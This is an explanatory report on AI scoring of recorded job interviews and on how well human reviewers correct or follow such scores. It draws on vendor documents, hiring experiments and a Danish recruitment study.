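# Switching off AI scoring in recorded interviews and having people review every submission

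## How recorded interviews are scored, and what human review can mean

A recorded interview has no interviewer present. The applicant opens a link, sees a set question, takes a short time to prepare and records an answer by webcam or microphone. The platform stores the answers to a handful of questions as one submission. Researchers call the format an asynchronous video interview because the applicant speaks at one time and any assessor watches at another. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Those who got a recorded interview had a minute to practise and up to two minutes to answer each of five questions.

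Employers use recorded interviews when they have far more applicants than their staff have time to interview. Goldman Sachs received 360,000 applications for 2,600 internships in 2025, according to Money Talks News. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* reports 141 applications per graduate post, based on a survey of 155 employers by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE). At that rate, an employer with 20 posts to fill would have about 2,800 applicants. If each recorded ten minutes of answers, watching every recording once would take about 470 hours. Universities that interview for selective courses are also short of interviewer time, and their applicants are often spread across time zones.

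Recording interviews removes the need to schedule them and gives every applicant the same questions, but it does not remove the 470 hours. Vendors sell the product's automated scoring as the way to do that.

### From speech to score

HireVue, an American company that runs one of the largest recorded-interview platforms, describes its scoring in unusual detail in its *2025 Explainability Statement*. For example, a question about a time an applicant had to change course on an assignment is meant to measure adaptability, one of 19 competencies that HireVue can score.

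The platform scores an answer automatically only if the applicant has consented to automated scoring and the recording contains enough speech to score. Otherwise, it flags the answer for a person to rate. An outside audit of HireVue found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, so a disproportionate share of their interviews went to human reviewers (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

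If both conditions hold, speech-recognition software from the company Rev.ai turns the answer into text. Every later step uses only that text, so any transcription error carries through to the score. The applicant's face, tone of voice and surroundings play no part.

A language model then converts the text of the answer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning in context. HireVue calls its model CUSTARD and built it on RoBERTa, an open model from Facebook. The word "green" gets different numbers in a sentence about a car than in one about carbon emissions, because the surrounding words differ. According to HireVue's 2026 guide for corporate buyers, the company used more than 1.5 million interview transcripts to tune a separate version of the model for each competency.

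The last step predicts a mark. HireVue trained about 60 raters to assess recorded answers against a rubric with five levels, from novice to expert, and two or three of them marked each answer. On the communication rubric, a novice's message is disorganised and lacks a clear purpose, while an expert's is well organised and proceeds in a logical order. HireVue then fitted a regression, a statistical model that weights the numbers in the vector to match the raters' marks as closely as possible. The fitting procedure also penalises matching quirks of the training answers that would not recur in new ones, and differences in score between demographic groups.

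An overall score is an average of such predictions. Avery and colleagues studied a platform, which they do not name, that follows the same scoring steps. It gives each answer a mark from 0 to 5 for communication and another for one other competency. HireVue sells the score as an input to the employer's decision. The employer sets any threshold and chooses whether recruiters see numbers or broad tiers.

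HireVue reports that its predicted scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with the raters' marks across 99,411 evaluated answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At that level, the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the marks. An undated HireVue help page, *The science behind AI scored*, gives a correlation of 0.77. Both figures come from the vendor and may overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which its raters disagreed widely. Human raters do not agree perfectly either. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, four professional recruiters rated the same 100 candidates, and their marks correlated at 0.66.

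### Why the model can repeat its raters' mistakes

The interview models learn from human marks, with no record of how well anyone later did the job, so they can pick up errors the raters share. Suppose one rater in three marks people down for saying "we" where an applicant could have said "I". The other raters' marks dilute the mistake. But if all the raters do this, the marks are too low, and a model that predicts them accurately will be wrong in the same direction for every later applicant. The model's correlation with the raters would not reveal the problem, because it would rise as the model learned their habit.

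HireVue claims that its scores resemble those of expert interviewers "without the unconscious biases". The claim rests on the penalty on group differences and on tests of the selection-rate ratio. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, and a value below 0.8 is the usual American warning sign. These checks can catch errors that track sex, race or age, but a shared dislike of roundabout storytelling would go undetected if it affected all the measured groups about equally.

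In a Money Talks News report, MIT professor Emilio Castilla argues more broadly that a system trained on past hiring decisions learns whatever flawed assumptions shaped them. The problem is milder for HireVue because its marks came from dedicated rating studies with a rubric and regular calibration sessions, but those marks are still people's opinions of recorded answers.

A recruiter working alone would not necessarily do better. Avery and colleagues followed their applicants on LinkedIn for about a year and found that the automated scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores of whether an applicant got a new job, found work or held a senior post. The recruiters' marks varied with the time of day and clustered in the middle of the scale. A model fitted to many people's marks keeps what those marks have in common and loses much of what is peculiar to any one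 person. The study's outcomes are only proxies, though, because they measure success in the job market rather than performance in the job advertised.

### The removal of facial analysis

Until March 2020, HireVue's models also analysed facial movements such as a smile or a furrowed brow. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that the company's use of AI on interview videos was unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, and told SHRM, the professional body for human-resources staff, that as language analysis improved, visual analysis no longer added significant value.

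Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data typically contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and about 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, then chief executive, said the gain was too small to justify the concern that using the data caused.

HireVue kept the score itself and, for a time, some features of speech. Zuloaga told SHRM in early 2021 that pauses and tone were still small factors, under review for bias. HireVue's current documents exclude these too from scored interviews, but the older description still circulates. McKelvey Connect's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025), a page for engineering students at Washington University in St. Louis, describes the tool as analysing facial expressions and tone. A vendor can therefore withdraw a contested input for sound reasons without changing the score's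 place in the hiring process.

### How common scoring is

Employers can use a recorded-interview platform without using its score. In 2021 Parker told Kahn that only about 20% of HireVue's customers had opted for the predictive scoring, and that the rest had people review the videos. He added that scoring was becoming more popular. Five years later it is very probably more common, but it is hard to say by how much because the 2026 surveys mostly measure something else.

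HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers, reports that 77% of human-resources leaders use AI weekly or daily, up from 54% in 2024, and that 41% trust such systems. The usage figure covers AI of every kind, including tools for scheduling and for writing job descriptions. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, surveyed 2,950 job seekers in five countries. Its *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 63% of those in the United States had already had an AI interview, while Irish Tech News' *AI interviews in Ireland are failing candidates* gives 36% for Ireland from the same survey. The term "AI interview" can mean a scored recording, but it also fits the conversational systems that Maurer (2026) describes in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, which conduct the interview themselves by chat, voice or video.

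The closest match comes from Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools. In its *AI impact on hiring 2026*, 18% of hiring managers report using AI-assisted video interviews, while 58% use AI to screen CVs and applications. It is unclear whether "assisted" means a score, a transcript or a summary.

There is less evidence from outside the vendors, and it is a year older. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment*, based on a 2025 survey of British student employers, found that AI-only assessment was still limited, at 15% for game-based tests and 8% for other psychometric tests. It gave no separate figure for recorded interviews. About 62% expected to use AI in recruitment within five years. More platforms are also offering automated scoring. In May 2026 VidCruiter (2026), another interview platform, added a tool that scores recorded answers against rubrics the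 client approves and gives a written rationale with each mark. Using AI at some stage of hiring now seems routine, while automated scoring of recorded answers seems established at large employers but, on the little evidence there is, still a minority practice.

### Three arrangements that all go by the name of human review

Vendors and employers commonly say that a person makes the final decision. That can be true of three quite different procedures, as the example of a fictional applicant shows.

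Farida applies for a graduate post at a bank that receives 1,000 submissions and will invite 150 people to a live interview. Asked about a change of plan, she describes how she lost access to the participants in her final-year project and rebuilt the study from public records. This is a good example of adaptability, but she spends the first minute on background and runs out of time before reaching the result. The software would give her submission 2.4 out of 5, which is in the bottom third.

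**With scoring off**, the platform produces no automated score, and people rate all 1,000 submissions. Farida's reviewer, using only the rubric, gives one of her answers 4 for adaptability and 2 for communication. A stricter colleague might have given it 3 and 2, so her chances depend on who watches her and how carefully.

In **score-assisted review of every submission**, the same reviewer sees "bottom tier" beside Farida's name before pressing play. The bank's policy still requires someone to watch every submission, and someone does open hers. The reviewer may listen to the end and give the same marks as before. Or, with 40 more submissions to get through, the reviewer may stop after the weak first minute because it seems to fit the label.

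**Filtering by score.** The bank sets a pass mark of 3, and its recruiters watch only the 300 submissions above it. They may watch these carefully, and they choose all 150 people who go forward, but nobody opens Farida's recording. The only human decision that affected her was the choice of pass mark, which somebody made without knowing about her.

It is uncertain how many employers filter this way. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote a Stanford study of AI-based candidate screening, told USA TODAY in a report republished by Money Talks News that she doubts many recruiters look at low-scoring applicants. This is an informed suspicion, not a measurement. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American human-resources staff. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of them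 said AI rejects applicants before a person reviews them. MyPerfectResume sells CV-writing tools, and the question was about job applications in general, so the 65% can't be used as an estimate for recorded interviews.

An employer can also use more than one arrangement at once. Applicants who opt out of HireVue's scoring answer the same questions, and recruiters rate them on the same rubric, even if the employer filters everyone else by score. Few applicants seem to opt out of the AI process; a HireVue executive said that 4% did at one client.

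### Over-reliance, anchoring and the opposite mistake

How well score-assisted review works depends on how the reviewer uses the score. Over-reliance means following an automated recommendation when the reviewer's own reading of the evidence should have led to a different decision. This happens if Farida's reviewer hears her whole answer, thinks it deserves a 4, and rejects her anyway because the software put her in the bottom tier. It also happens if the reviewer stops after a minute because the label seems to make further listening unnecessary.

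Anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later judgement towards it, is less visible. A reviewer who would have given Farida a 4 sees the software's 2.4 and gives her a 3, sincerely believing that the mark is right, and may deny having taken any notice of the software. This can happen without the reviewer accepting any recommendation, and even if they watch the interview carefully. Avery and colleagues found that the recruiters in their study, who saw no automated score, tended to mark an applicant's later answers close to the mark they had given the first. Turning off AI scoring therefore removes only the anchor set by the software.

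Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice from the software, which researchers often call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. For example, another applicant might give excellent answers but mumble in a badly lit room. The software scores his transcript at 4.3. A reviewer who dislikes his delivery lowers the score to 2, although delivery hardly matters for the job, and the bank loses a strong candidate.

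The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is, by itself, little evidence of whether they improve its decisions. Suppose the score leads to the right recommendation for 90 of 100 applicants, and reviewers overrule it 10 times. If they overrule the 10 wrong recommendations, every decision is right. If they overrule 10 correct recommendations and accept the 10 wrong ones, 20 decisions are wrong, twice as many as with the software alone. The override rate is 10% in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires an independent standard, such as ratings of the same submissions by people who never saw the score.

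## Whether reviewers correct a score they can see: controlled experiments

An employer that worries about errors in its automated score can have people review the score or switch it off. Review is the better choice only if reviewers use what is good in the score and depart from it when it is wrong. Live recruitment seldom shows whether they do, because nobody sees what the same reviewer would have decided without the score. In an experiment, researchers can show advice to some people, hide it from others, and plant errors in it.

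The experiments below used CVs or other short written profiles, not recorded interviews. They bear on a reviewer watching Farida's submission only by analogy.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow racially biased advice when they screen CVs. They recruited American adults online and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios from 528 of them. The participants were members of the public, and their most common answer when asked about hiring experience was that they had a small amount.

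Each scenario described a job and showed five CVs. The participant had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and a separate group of raters had judged their work histories to be of similar quality. Two of the four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student or heritage societies signalled race, and all the candidates were men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, with experience for a different job. Anyone who left him out had to favour one racial group by choosing two of its candidates and only one from the other.

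The first scenario came without advice, and the next three came with simulated AI recommendations, in random order. Balanced advice recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers had three real language models rank similar CVs, then copied or reversed the models' racial preferences. The real models favoured White candidates for both well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and low-paid ones, such as housekeeper.

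The table compares how often the advice favoured White candidates with how often people did so by choosing two White candidates and one other.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
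| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices without advice did not differ significantly from their choices with balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they matched it so closely that the two rates did not differ significantly. They detectably resisted the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then they went against it in about one in ten scenarios for well-paid jobs and one in seven for low-paid jobs.

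The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because even the disfavoured group got one place in every scenario. Under severe bias towards White candidates for well-paid jobs, about 95% of the qualified White candidates got an interview, compared with 55% of the others. That is a selection-rate ratio of 0.58, well below the 0.8 warning level. The moderate bias copied from real models gives a ratio of about 0.71.

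The candidates were equally good, and the CVs gave participants no reason to leave out one of the four rather than another. Using the recommendation to break the tie therefore made no single choice worse, and the harm appears only across many choices. This means the experiment measures how people break ties more than whether they correct plain mistakes, and it probably overstates how often a reviewer would follow advice to prefer a weak candidate to a strong one. Ties are common in real selection, though. A bank that invites 150 people out of 1,000 will have dozens of applicants close to the cutoff, and a consistent bias in choosing between them changes who is invited.

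Some participants were not reading closely. They chose the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended, in 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios. The researchers dropped those scenarios and others in which an error had produced the wrong mix of recommendations. Participants earned $8.65 however well they chose.

### Doubting the advice did not protect people from it

After the task, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good the advice was and how much it had mattered to them. People who thought it good or important tended to make more biased choices. But when severely biased advice went against White candidates for well-paid jobs, even people who called the advice poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates than when they had no advice.

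Among participants who said that the advice was unimportant, choices moved by only 4% on average when severe bias fitted a familiar stereotype, with White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones. When the bias ran the other way, their choices moved by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was easier to notice. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated, but it is plausible that reviewers resist the kinds of error they have heard about and miss unfamiliar ones. For example, if a model learned to score roundabout storytelling lower because its raters shared a dislike of it, reviewers might not notice.

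As a possible remedy, the study also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs, while others took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how quickly someone pairs, say, White faces with high-status words. According to the paper's abstract, taking it first can make participants 13% more likely to select candidates who do not fit race-and-status stereotypes.

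That result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks changed the pattern of choices between well-paid and low-paid jobs (p = 0.006), but no individual comparison between people who took the test first and people who took it second was significant. Test scores did not predict choices. The analysis also pooled scenarios with and without advice, so it does not show that the test made anyone less dependent on the software. This evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on the test as a safeguard.

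### Professionals who followed good and bad advice equally little

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment with professionals, and the results look almost opposite. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

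The researchers wanted a task with a right answer, so they first had 528 members of the public, the "applicants", add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The applicants also played a lending game, in which they received a loan of 100 units, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to. The profiles gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an "interview score" based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

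About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and graded men above women and Germans above Italians. The screen showed plus and minus grades for each characteristic and overall. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

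The Commission has summarised the outcome in two ways that seem to conflict. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not.

Both summaries are right. The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one about equally, and neither very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time with either AI, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who read only the later summary could think the professionals relied heavily on the AI, which the data do not support.

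A weak influence can still change who gets selected if it always favors the same group. Suppose the software recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and the reviewers would otherwise choose men and women equally often. If they pick the recommended person 55% of the time, they select 550 men and 450 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.82, just above the warning level.

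In the experiment, professionals working alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men when they used the generic AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the same data, also describes a new bias against women in its executive summary, but its detailed analysis describes a smaller preference for women overall and a reversal among male professionals. According to both publications, the generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

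The fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants. Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred a certain kind of applicant tended to choose that kind, to about the same degree with either AI or with none. The earlier Commission summary reasonably describes overseers as ignoring advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences", but the advice did not make those preferences stronger.

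The professionals also had little idea of how they had used the advice. Those who said they relied on it were no more likely to have followed it. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated theirs, although the researchers had told them what it did. In Wilson and colleagues' study, too, some participants dismissed the advice but were still influenced by it. These findings are good reason to distrust any audit of human review that consists of asking reviewers whether they think for themselves.

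### Whether advice made decisions more accurate

Two older experiments help show whether people choose better with advice than without it. Wilson and colleagues could not address this question because their candidates were equally good.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from the idea that better software makes people less careful. Suppose, for example, that a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and that reading a CV properly always reveals the right decision but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2. Reading is then worth 0.8. If the software leaves the recruiter 70% sure, following it without reading is worth 0.7 on average, so the recruiter reads the CV and is always right. If better software leaves the recruiter 85% sure, following it without reading is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops reading and accuracy falls to 85%.

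Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. The CVs came from an international survey of adult skills that had also measured each person's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to pick out the people who were good at maths. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no advice or advice from a lower-quality, a high-quality or a perfect AI, and the recruiters knew which they had. Those with the high-quality AI spent less time and effort on each CV than those with the lower-quality one, and made less accurate decisions. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who did well with the weaker AI but worse than novices when the advice was very good.

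The drop in effort is more convincing than the drop in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference between the two AIs is one percentage point. It was clearer on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even there it only just reached significance. Collins also points out that the researcher described the two AIs differently, as performing "well" or "very well", so the description may have mattered more than the quality. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate and is more hopeful about the results for time and effort.

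His figures also don't quite fit the title. The stronger AI was right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who had really fallen asleep and agreed with everything would have scored about 85%. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled at least a tenth of its recommendations, mostly wrongly, even though they spent less effort.

For *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), Peng, Nushi and colleagues recruited online workers in 2019. Each worker saw eight real biographies, with names and job titles removed, and had to pick the four that belonged to a given occupation, such as teachers from among teachers and professors. Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a simple model based on which words appeared in the text, from a neural network, or from random selection. The screen looked the same in every case.

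The table gives the results of the three experiments that had a right answer. The figures for Peng and colleagues are averages over six occupations.

| Experiment | Measure | People alone | People with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, fair AI | Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, generic AI | Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
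| Dell’Acqua, weaker AI | Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 75% |
| Dell’Acqua, stronger AI | Correct decisions | 72.3% | 74.4% | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues, word-based model | Correct selections | 57.5% | 71.5% | 82.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, neural network | Correct selections | 57.5% | 65.7% | 85.2% |

People with advice did worse than the advice alone, except in one case where the two were about equal. On these tasks, adding a reviewer to a good score made the result less accurate, and taking the score away from the reviewer either made no difference or reduced accuracy further. These experiments don't support the argument that scoring should be switched off because people judge better.

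There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the table. First, in all three experiments the software predicted the same outcome that the researchers then marked people on. A recorded-interview score predicts the marks that trained raters would give, which are not what employers are hiring for. Second, the models in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had learned from the same applicants the professionals were choosing between, which probably overstates the models' accuracy. Even so, the fair AI's hiring advice was of little use, since the people it recommended solved 61.2 sums on average, compared with 61 for the average applicant.

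Average accuracy can also hide how much advice sways people. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, coin-toss recommendations left overall accuracy almost unchanged. People working alone made a mistake on about 43% of the biographies, but people given wrong coin-toss advice followed it about 62% of the time. Accuracy barely changed because right advice helped people about as much as wrong advice misled them. That balance would not help Farida if her submission got a misleading label and someone else's got a correct one by luck.

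People followed the word-based model's wrong recommendations about 76% of the time, against 62% for the neural network's. They also took on some of the word-based model's bias. That model was 23 percentage points better at spotting female paralegals than male ones. People working alone had a gap of 9 points, which rose to 15 with the word-based model and fell to 3 with the neural network. For surgeons, people using the word-based model showed a gap of 16 points in favour of men, the same as the model's own. Peng and colleagues read this as bias passing from the software to people, but the surgeon result doesn't clearly support that reading, because a gap of 13 points also appeared with coin-toss advice, which had no significant bias to pass on.

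### Why people followed advice in one experiment and ignored it in another

The two large experiments differ most obviously in how much information participants had besides the advice. Wilson and colleagues removed nearly every reason to prefer one candidate to another, so only the recommendation separated them. They also cite Cao and Huang (2022), who found that people relied too heavily on AI less often when the task was easy. The Joint Research Centre's task was hard too, and professionals working alone did no better than chance. But it may not have felt hard, because the profiles differed in education, age and income, and most people have a view on what those mean. The researchers had also just asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they preferred and shown them their answers in a table, which probably encouraged them to use their own criteria.

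Difficulty in the ordinary sense is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers will follow a score. They are likely to follow it when they have no view of their own, but may not when they have one, even a bad one. Reviewers are probably less likely to correct a wrong score for an applicant whose answers fall in the middle of the rubric than for one who is plainly excellent.

Incentives explain less than one might expect. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no financial reason to choose carefully, which may have made them readier to accept whatever was on the screen. But the Joint Research Centre's professionals didn't follow the AI even though they would generally have earned more by doing so. In interviews afterwards, some complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. Without feedback, people cannot learn when to trust the software, even if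 they are paid for good decisions. Recruiters are often in the same position, since they rarely hear how the people they rejected got on.

Seeing an AI's errors seems to affect people more than being warned about them. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. The Joint Research Centre told professionals that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it no less than the fair one. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would presumably have even less effect.

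The effect of expertise is unclear. The two large experiments differed in country, pay, task and display as well as in who took part, so comparing them does not establish that professionals resist advice and the public accepts it. Within Wilson and colleagues' sample, people with more hiring experience were no better at resisting biased advice. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did better than the software when its advice was weak but worse when its advice was good, so their experience helped or hurt depending on how often the software was right.

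Wilson and colleagues cite two studies from 2022, by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux and by Gonzalez and colleagues, in which traits such as extraversion and self-confidence influenced how likely recruiters were to trust AI recommendations. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants, who were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions and least willing to let it judge applicants' softer qualities. They thought they could assess individual cases better themselves. These attitudes may well be sincere, but neither reported reliance nor a low opinion of the advice reliably predicted behaviour. A recruiter's preference for human judgement is therefore weak evidence that they will use their own.

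### From CVs to recorded interviews

Watching a submission takes far longer than reading a CV. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, while Farida's answers might run for ten minutes. A reviewer who accepts the "bottom tier" label after one minute saves the other nine. In Dell'Acqua's model, people follow the software without checking more often when a careful decision takes more effort, so reviewers could rely on a score more heavily with recordings than with CVs.

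A recording also gives the reviewer much more to go on than a CV does. Someone who has heard Farida explain how she rebuilt her study has a vivid impression to weigh against a score of 2.4, and the professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre specifically doubted that AI could rate an interview. Reviewers might therefore overrule the score more often than they would with a CV. Some of those decisions would help good applicants, and others would penalize people for an accent or a badly lit room. CV experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger.

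The experiments also measure the wrong thing for some purposes. They record which candidates people chose, three from five or one from two, whereas a reviewer working through submissions marks each one on a rubric. Anchoring might turn a 4 into a 3 without changing that day's decision, but the lower mark would matter later, when the employer ranked candidates by their marks. Wilson and colleagues call for tests with scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations. Their participants also saw the simulated advice in only three scenarios. A recruiter who uses the same platform for a year might learn where it goes wrong, or might stop checking for errors.

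These experiments also don't show how much unfairness would remain if an employer switched the score off. Without advice, Wilson and colleagues' participants treated the racial groups about equally, but the Joint Research Centre's professionals favoured women and Germans. A recording reveals age, appearance and accent, which a CV partly hides. Switching off a biased score removes one source of unfairness but leaves the reviewers' own bias, which could be smaller or larger than the score's.

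A direct test would use real submissions that a separate panel had already marked without seeing any score. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see the AI's actual score, a score shifted up or down by a point, or no score. All reviewers would use the same rubric. If 100 reviewers gave Farida an average of 3.8 for adaptability without seeing a score, and another 100 gave her an average of 3.2 after seeing a score of 2.4, the anchoring effect would be 0.6 points. Comparing both averages with the panel's marks would show whether seeing the score had made reviewers' judgements better or worse, and the platform's playback log would show how many reviewers had stopped watching after the first minute.

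## What human review changed in live recruitment and admissions

Evidence from live selection is messier than evidence from experiments, but it comes from recruiters doing their normal work with applicants who want a job. Some researchers also followed the applicants afterwards.

Human review may change who gets through, how well they do afterwards, and how much time selection takes. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. The studies below all come from employers. A university can learn from them how reviewers behave, but how long people stayed in a routine service job gives little evidence of who will do well on a degree course.

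### Recruiters and a recommendation list at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, as they looked for candidates for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. The study used CVs, and the recruiters were deciding whom to contact about a job, a much earlier step than assessing an interview.

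For each vacancy, an AI compared the job advert with a database of more than 180,000 CVs and showed the recruiter the 100 best matches. The recruiter could look through this list and then search the database by hand, or skip it and search straight away. Jobindex asked recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy. It hid names, photos, dates of birth and gender in the search results.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by the selection-rate ratio of women to men:

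(women contacted ÷ women with a CV online) ÷ (men contacted ÷ men with a CV online)

For example, suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 1,000 of the men. At a ratio of 0.813, they contact 813 of the women, compared with 1,000 at a ratio of 1. The researchers calculated the ratio for each month and averaged the results. They inferred many people's gender from their first names, but the pattern was the same when they used only people who had stated their gender.

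| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| People contacted from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| People contacted after later manual searches | The same 37,070 | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when the recruiter had checked the list | The same 37,070 | 0.854 |

The first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted.

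The best evidence for human review comes from the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters checked the list. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters picked had a ratio of 0.791. Both figures cover the same vacancies and lists, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap. Looking further down the list can't alone explain it either, because the ratio for all 100 names was even lower, at 0.659.

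It is less clear why the recruiters' choices were more equal. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helped. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates they saw to 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. The researchers also suggest recruiters may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, though hidden names and photos would have made one harder to put together. The AI had learned from candidates' responses to earlier contacts, some of them probably from before September 2021, when recruiters could still see names and photos. It may have picked up preferences that recruiters could no longer act on as easily.

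### Why the Jobindex figures don't say whether to remove the AI

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list and then searched manually reached 0.854 overall, the highest figure for any complete process in the study. Recruiters working alone reached 0.813. Within the combined process, choices from the AI's list reached 0.791 and the manual searches reached 0.876. Comparing only the 0.791 with the 0.813 could support removing the AI, but it leaves out those manual searches. Going by the averages, only about a quarter of the people contacted in the combined process came from the AI's list.

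Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are "more than the sum" of their parts, and suggest that seeing the list first improved the later searches. The data don't establish this, because recruiters chose whether to use the list for each vacancy, often based on how difficult the job looked and which industry it was in, rather than at random. If they tended to skip the list for building jobs, for example, where few women have a matching CV, the ratio for skipped vacancies would be lower even if the list had no effect.

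There is some sign of this in the AI's own lists, which it produced even for vacancies where the recruiter ignored them. The ratio for all 100 names was 0.659 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.642 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 for the skipped ones. The two groups differed by about 0.05 before any recruiter had chosen anybody. Among only the AI's top candidates, the difference is about 0.03. The mix of jobs could therefore account for most or all of the 0.041 gap that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people and AI (they report 0.063, but their averages give 0.041).

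The study gives employers a reason to let people choose from an AI's list instead of automatically contacting the top-ranked candidates, but it doesn't establish whether employers should keep the list. Jobindex could test this by showing the list for a random half of vacancies and hiding it for the rest.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of fairness because it compares the people contacted with everyone who had a CV online, whatever their occupation. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated male and female electricians alike. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by calculating the ratio within each of 87 job categories, though people's qualifications also differ within a category. Women still had the lower contact rate in 85% of the categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are from women,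 but 1.39 for executives and board members.

A recorded-interview score is also a different kind of advice from the Jobindex list, which suggests people to contact and doesn't rate the other 180,000. The recruiter can still find those people by searching. Farida's reviewer has a fixed set of submissions, and Farida's is labelled poor. Recruiters may find it easier to add people an AI has missed than to accept someone it has scored low.

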